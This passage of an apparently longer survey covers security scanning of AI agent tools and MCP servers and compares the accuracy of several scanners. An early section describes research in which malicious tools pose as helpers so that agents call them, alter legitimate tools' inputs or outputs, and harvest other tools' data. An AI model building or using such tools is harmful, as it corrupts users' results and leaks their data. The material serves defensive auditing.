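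The requests also make the results look a little worse than ordinary use would, because they steer the agent through a chosen sequence. A confirmed flaw shows that the agent can follow the chain, but a typical user's request might not lead it there. ChainFuzzer would also miss the simplest data leaks. An agent could read a private file and email it to an attacker without anything reaching one of the five kinds of sink. Toxic flow analysis is better for detecting that kind of leak.

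### Malicious tools among honest ones

Untrusted content can also come from another tool in the same session. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied tools whose metadata describes them as helping a legitimate tool, so that agents will call them too. LangChain's YouTube search tool expects a single piece of text containing the keywords and the number of results, separated by a comma. The researchers wrote a second tool, described as preparing this text. Agents called it just before the search, and it could replace the keywords with its own. A tool can also run after its target. One of the team's examples was described as validating stock data, but it raised the prices by 10%.

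Li, Cui and colleagues call this polluting. In harvesting, the malicious tool has an argument for information such as the user's current address, and the model fills it in from other tools' results, so the malicious tool can get their data without breaking into them.

Their scanner, Chord, tests how easily this can happen to a given tool. A language model generates one malicious tool designed to run before the target and another designed to run after it. For each malicious tool, Chord gives an agent five different tasks and records whether the agent calls the tool. If fewer than three attempts succeed, Chord rewrites the tool's description and tries again. It then tests harvesting and polluting separately, also in rounds of five.

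The team started with 281 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex collections and could run 66 without paid accounts or elaborate preparation.

| Framework | Tools tested | Hijacked | Harvested | Polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| LlamaIndex | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 66 | 50 (76%) | 48 (73%) | 45 (68%) |

The last two percentages are shares of all 66 tools, not of the hijacked tools as the paper's introduction states. Among the 50 hijacked tools, harvesting succeeded for 96% and polluting for 90%.

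A tool entered these counts if the attack worked in at least one round of five, in either position. Even an attack with a 10% chance of success per round would be counted about 65% of the time over the ten rounds. Most hijackings were far more reliable than that. In both frameworks, the median success rate among hijacked tools was 100% when the malicious tool ran first. Polluting was less reliable, and worked in two or more rounds of five on only about half of the polluted tools.

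Li, Cui and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand and found no false positives, so the recorded attacks did happen. This doesn't mean that the 50 tools have faulty code, because the weakness is mostly in how the model chooses tools and what it passes to them. The agents in these tests ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might be harder to attack this way.

Chord avoids testing every combination of tools by supplying one member of each pair itself. For 30 tools, it tests 60 pairings (each tool with one malicious tool before it and one after it) instead of the 870 ordered pairs the tools can form with each other. It therefore can't detect whether one of the 30 is already malicious, so auditors still need metadata and code scanners for that. It can identify legitimate tools that give a malicious one a good pretext. The YouTube tool's unusual input format is one such pretext, which the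 tool's author could remove by accepting the keywords and the number as separate arguments.

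## Judging a scanner and sorting its alerts

All the methods described so far produce alerts, and someone has to judge how many to believe. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 distinct MCP servers, and used AI agents to install and repair servers until more than 37,000 worked. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the team checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were true. The scanners' results were also clearly inconsistent with one another.

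Most of the flagged servers could still be vulnerable, because one figure is a share of servers and the other is a share of alerts. If half of all alerts are true and a server has four unrelated ones, the chance that at least one is true is about 94%. But the flags barely help an auditor choose which servers to examine, because 97% of servers are flagged.

Scanners of other software disagree too. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners of skills for OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent. They disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills all three covered. On a reference set of 276 cases, their precision (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) ranged from 50.74% to 74.84%, and their recall (the share of bad items that they flag) from 21.67% to 61.06%. Running all three would still have missed some bad items, because about 24% of the cases that none of them flagged deserved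 a flag.

Dependency checkers have an easier task, matching packages against published records, but they rarely agree either. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) ran three of them on public container images and recorded 80.7 million distinct findings. All three scanners reported only 2.7% of these, while 66.8% came from just one scanner. The paper concludes that relying on the best single scanner means missing about one vulnerability in three. That estimate assumes every finding is correct, so a scanner could score better on this measure by raising more false alarms.

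### A test with 130 vulnerable and 130 sound servers

To measure a scanner's accuracy, a tester must know beforehand which servers are vulnerable, because agreement between scanners can't show which scanner is right. Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 260 servers, half of which had a known taint-style vulnerability. They drew the other half from their GitHub collection and matched it to the vulnerable half in programming language and number of tools. Two security experts audited each server in that matched half and found no exploitable taint-style flaw.

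| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged (of 130) | Share missed | Sound servers flagged (of 130) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 | 73.1% | 32 | 24.6% |
| McpSafetyScanner | 47 | 63.8% | 56 | 43.1% |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 7.7% | 0 | 0% |

The false positive rate is the share of sound servers that a scanner flags. Cisco's scanner flagged almost as many sound servers as vulnerable ones, and McpSafetyScanner flagged more. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, so the test gives no evidence that either scanner can tell a server with a taint-style flaw from one without.

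This is partly because the scanners look for different things. Sun and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner with a language model that judged tool descriptions, and you can rarely tell from a description that the code passes an argument to a shell. They don't mention using Cisco's behavioural analyser, which reads source code and might have done better. Some alerts on "sound" servers could also be correct, since the experts checked only for taint-style flaws. McpSafetyScanner normally writes a report in prose, so Sun and colleagues changed its prompt to get a yes-or-no verdict.

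The scoring probably favoured the two older scanners in one respect, because a "vulnerable" verdict on a vulnerable server apparently counted as a success even if the scanner reported the wrong flaw. Zhao and colleagues scored mcp-scan just as leniently in their test on 120 malicious servers.

VIPER-MCP had a bigger advantage, because it had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Removing those servers would shrink its lead but not reverse the ranking. VIPER-MCP found at least 84% of the 63 servers whose flaws other people had reported. McpSafetyScanner could have found at most 75% of them, assuming all 47 of its successes were in that group, and Cisco's scanner at most 56%. The 63 servers still suit VIPER-MCP better than a neutral sample would. Sun and colleagues started with 146 candidate CVEs and dropped those in languages that VIPER-MCP can't analyse, along with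 those that didn't concern servers.

### The same scanners on ordinary servers

Half of the servers in this test were vulnerable, so 35 of the 67 flags from Cisco's scanner were right, a precision of 52%. In an ordinary collection, far fewer servers are vulnerable and precision is much lower. If *p* is the share of servers that are vulnerable, *r* is the scanner's recall and *f* is its false positive rate, then

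precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 servers are vulnerable. At the rates from the test, Cisco's scanner would flag about 11 of the 40 (26.9%) and about 236 of the other 960 (24.6%). Its precision would be 4.4%, compared with 4% for picking servers at random. An auditor would have to examine 247 flagged servers to find 11 vulnerable ones and would still miss 29.

When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision more than finding every flaw does. The precision of Cisco's scanner would rise only to about 14% if it caught all 40 vulnerable servers at its current false positive rate. It would rise to about 33% if the scanner kept its current recall but cut its false positive rate to 2.3%.

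VIPER-MCP flagged none of the 130 sound servers, but its false positive rate may not be zero. A scanner that wrongly flags 2.3% of sound servers would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 130. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged (of 40) | Sound servers flagged (of 960) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 11 | 236 | 4.4% |
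| McpSafetyScanner | 14 | 414 | 3.4% |
| VIPER-MCP, if its false positive rate is 0% | 37 | 0 | 100% |
| VIPER-MCP, if its false positive rate is 2.3% | 37 | 22 | 63% |

The assumption of 40 in 1,000 may also be too high for taint-style flaws. Hou and colleagues confirmed such flaws in 87 of 15,452 repositories, or about 6 in 1,000, though they certainly missed some. At that rate, and with a false positive rate of 2.3%, only about a fifth of VIPER-MCP's flags would be correct. It would still be by far the best of the three, but this test is not enough reason for an auditor to treat its alerts as proven.

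### Six analysers on the same 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with five alternatives on the 273 servers that had returned at least one successful result to ToFu. In one alternative, Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose language model, did a plain code review and gave a verdict on each tool. ToFu flagged 118 servers. The last column below shows how many of those each alternative would also flag, on average, if its flags were unrelated to ToFu's.

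| Analyser | Servers flagged (of 273) | Also flagged by ToFu | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 review | 119 | 71 | 51 |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 | 41 |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 | 40 |
| VIPER-MCP, static stage | 48 | 36 | 21 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 46 | 23 | 20 |

VIPER-MCP's static stage agrees with ToFu far more often than chance would predict, which makes sense because both analyse what happens to a tool's arguments. Cisco's scanner agrees barely more often than chance. Its behavioural analyser was switched on this time, but it ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a much weaker model than the GPT-5.4 that Sun and colleagues used. Some of the agreement among the other analysers may only reflect server size, since every analyser has more to flag on a server with many tools.

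The counts can't be used to rank the analysers. Ananto and colleagues reviewed ToFu's findings by hand, which reduced the number of servers it flagged from 147 to 118, but they apparently did not do the same for the other analysers. The Sonnet 5 review flagged one more server than ToFu, but it is unclear how many of its flags are correct. The sample also favours ToFu, because it includes only servers that ran under ToFu. CodeQL and Sonnet 5 could also have examined the other 1,131 servers with tools.

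The analysers also count different things. ToolFuzz reports errors and wrong answers, most of which don't affect security. Cisco's scanner flagged 46 servers, 29 of them only through its pattern rules, which match words in the metadata that suggest a powerful tool. These rules contributed to its 44 alerts on the Sitecore server, which offers a tool for running PowerShell scripts. CodeQL raised 59 alerts on a Google Workspace server. On that server and two others, its alerts were about problems such as logging variables with sensitive names and disabling certificate checks. These may be worth fixing, but they are different from an argument that reaches a dangerous operation.

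Of the 273 servers, 206 (75%) were flagged by at least one of the six analysers. An auditor who ran all six and treated any flag as a warning would therefore get warnings about most of the servers, though a smaller share than MCPZoo's 97%.

VIPER-MCP's agent then tried to confirm the alerts from the static stage and succeeded on 11 servers. ToFu had also flagged seven of these. On the other four, the exploited tool is meant to run code or commands that the caller supplies. For example, the agent had an AppleScript tool read a system file, and VIPER-MCP's judge accepted this as an exploit. ToFu called the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because none of its selected checks treats a script as hostile input when the tool is meant to run scripts.

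Sun and colleagues also exclude such tools from their definition of a vulnerability, so these four are false alarms by their own rule. Four in 273 servers is about 1.5%, a rate that their test of 130 sound servers did not rule out. VIPER-MCP evidently can't always recognise the tools that its designers meant to exclude, so an auditor has to check for them by hand. Confirmation also takes many calls to language models. VIPER-MCP made about 40,000 on the 273 servers, compared with about 4,900 for Cisco's scanner.

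A server that ToFu passes isn't necessarily sound either. The other analysers flagged 88 servers that ToFu did not. In about 63% of such cases, ToFu never reached the tool's main code because the server failed to start, hung or rejected every input at an early check. Some of these failures were presumably intermittent, since every server in the comparison had worked at least once. On the Sitecore server, where nearly all calls failed at login, Sonnet 5 flagged seven tools from the code alone. Two of the alerts were for fetching an address that the caller supplies. Ananto and colleagues point out that a dynamic tester could confirm these only with a working Sitecore account.

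### Trend Micro's sweep with language models

Reading code doesn't require a working server, so a language model can review thousands of repositories. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe such a sweep by the security company Trend Micro. An agent based on Google's Gemini searched about 19,000 MCP repositories and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. The researchers then asked the same model to remove hallucinations and unproven cases, and it kept just over 15,000. They gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. The researchers read all 438 themselves and confirmed that 93 of them (21.2%) were exploitable.

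The Gemini model discarded about 15% of its own findings, while the Claude agent discarded 81% of the findings it received. This suggests that a model's review of its own alerts is a weak filter, although the two had different instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

In 56.4% of the 438 rejected findings, the agent overlooked the context of the code. In some of these, it reported an SQL injection that let a caller write to a database, although the tool already allowed writing. In 17%, the agent reported missing authentication even though it had been instructed not to. Another 5.3% were real vulnerabilities but very unlikely to be exploited.

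Oliveira and Fiser also rejected some flaws in servers that run on the user's own machine, reasoning that an attacker who can talk to such a server directly has already broken in. But if the attacker can act through the model, as Sun and colleagues assume, some of these flaws would count as vulnerabilities. Oliveira and Fiser concede that some of the findings they rejected for lack of context may be exploitable.

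Oliveira and Fiser's estimate for the whole collection mistakenly applies a share of findings to a count of repositories. Of the 2,287 sampled findings, 93 (4.1%) were real. They multiply this share by 19,000 repositories to get about 770, and describe the result as about 4% of repositories. They should have multiplied it by the 15,000 findings on the list, which gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The 93 confirmed cases were in 68 repositories. If the rest cluster at least as much, the 610 would be in at most about 450 repositories, or 2.4% of the total.

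The true number could still be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the Claude agent discarded. If 5% of them were real, the sample would contain another 92 vulnerabilities and the estimate would double. Oliveira and Fiser allow for this by assuming that the agent kept between 60% and 100% of the real vulnerabilities, and their range extends up to 1,650. They did not measure that share, although reading a hundred or so of the discarded findings would have given them a rough idea. They also have no estimate of what the first agent overlooked.

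### What a report on a scanner should state

These studies are hard to compare because they differ in what they count and how they check it. A report on a scanner should state which class of flaw the scanner looks for, what unit the testers counted, how they knew the right answers, which servers they left out, and how they confirmed the alerts.

| | Sun and colleagues' comparison | Ananto and colleagues' comparison | Oliveira and Fiser's sweep | Kraishan's census |
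|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of flaw | Taint-style flaws | Different for each analyser | Any exploitable flaw except missing authentication | Eight classes |
| Unit | Servers | Servers | Findings, then repositories | Findings and servers |
| Source of right answers | Known flaws, and an expert audit of sound servers | None for the comparison as a whole | The researchers' own reading | One person's labels |
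| Left out | Servers that would not run, and unsupported languages | 1,131 of 1,404 servers with tools | Findings that an agent had discarded | 7,290 of 21,643 servers, for lack of code |
| Confirmation | Monitored sinks for VIPER-MCP, none for the others | By hand for ToFu only | By hand | By hand, on a sample |

The class of flaw determines which cases to count when calculating a scanner's detection rate. In their test of MCP-BiFlow, Hou and colleagues scored Ant Group's MCPScan at 11 out of 32, or 34%. That total counts as misses six cases on which they say they could not evaluate MCPScan. Without those six, the rate is 42%. Buyers need the lower figure to judge how much one scanner will cover, while developers need the higher one to judge how well it does its job.

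Testing a scanner requires correct labels for the items it passed as well as those it flagged. Kraishan is unusually careful about this and labelled 120 files in which the pattern scanner had found nothing. Two contained a real issue, a rate of 1.7%, which Kraishan describes as small. But the scan covered 248,817 files, and 1.7% of the unflagged ones is about 4,000. At the measured precision, only around 3,000 of the scanner's 4,719 findings are real issues. If the 120 files were typical, the scanner missed more than half of the issues it was looking for. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the share missed could be from about 30% to over 80%.

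A report should also include the servers that a scanner could not examine, because leaving them out can make the scanner look more thorough than it is. A dynamic scanner that reports flaws in 10% of the servers it tested may have tested only those that need no account. Kraishan sets a good example by listing why servers went unexamined. For instance, 2,548 pointed to repositories that were no longer available, and 263 yielded no files within the download limits. Kraishan left all of these out of the percentages instead of counting them as sound.

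The method of confirmation matters because "confirmed" can mean anything from a second opinion by a language model to an observed effect on a running server. *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a string that looks like a leaked password but is only a placeholder. Its scanner requires evidence from a running server for risks such as command injection, and analyses the text for risks in metadata and results. On a benchmark of 1,880 runnable cases, the scanner's F1 score was 0.879 for command injection and 0.942 for file access. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R).

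Scanners with different weaknesses can get the same F1 score. The score of 0.879 would fit a scanner with 80% precision and 97.5% recall, but also one with 97.5% precision and 80% recall, which would waste very little of an auditor's time but miss a fifth of the flaws. Precision also depends on how many of the benchmark's cases are vulnerable, so neither precision nor F1 carries over to ordinary servers. The false positive rate and recall are more useful because a reader can put them into the formula above with a realistic share of vulnerable servers.

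A report should also name the scanner's version, its settings and any language model it used. The two comparisons tested Cisco's scanner with different models and apparently different components, so the scanner has no single false positive rate.

### Which alerts to read first

A scanner's overall precision is a poor guide to any one alert, because it can be excellent for one class of flaw and terrible for another. Kraishan hand-labelled 42 alerts from each of seven classes. (The eighth, tool poisoning, produced no alerts in 14,353 servers, which rules out little more than obvious wording.)

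| Class | Real alerts (of 42) | Precision | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | 39 | 93% | Low |
| Caller's access token passed on to another service | 33 | 79% | High |
| Network access without authentication | 30 | 71% | High |
| Fetching an unchecked address | 30 | 71% | Medium |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 | 38% | Medium |
| Overly broad permissions | 10 | 24% | Medium |
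| Command injection | 7 | 17% | High |

The scanner does well when the suspicious text is itself the problem, and badly when whether there is a problem depends on what the program later does with a value. Kraishan recommends letting alerts in the more precise classes, such as unpinned dependencies and passed-on tokens, block a software release automatically. For command injection and overly broad permissions, a data-flow analysis should confirm the alert before a person reads it.

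Of the labelled alerts, 56% were real, but that figure gives each class equal weight. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged in it would raise precision to about 68%, mainly because network access without authentication is common. Kraishan corrects the results class by class, multiplying the share of servers flagged by the precision for that class. This reduces the estimated share of servers with a command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%, and the share with any high-severity flaw from 11.14% to roughly 7.6%.

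Alerts should be sorted by severity as well as precision, because the most reliable alerts in the table are about the least serious problem. An auditor checking a single server should still read every command injection alert, even if five out of six are false. Only 152 servers in the census had such an alert, so even a registry operator could run a taint analysis on all of them and read the alerts that remain.

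Popularity helps little in deciding which servers to examine first. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of findings. High-severity findings were least common in the most popular tenth of servers, where 7.5% had one, but they were most common in the second-least popular tenth, at 18.6%. Larger codebases had more findings, perhaps partly because they give a pattern scanner more chances to raise a false alarm.

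A server's version history is more informative. Servers that had silently changed their description or destination had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that the silent changes and the findings are both signs of careless maintenance. The findings are unconfirmed alerts, so the link to real flaws is less certain. But the history is public, and an auditor can check it without source code.
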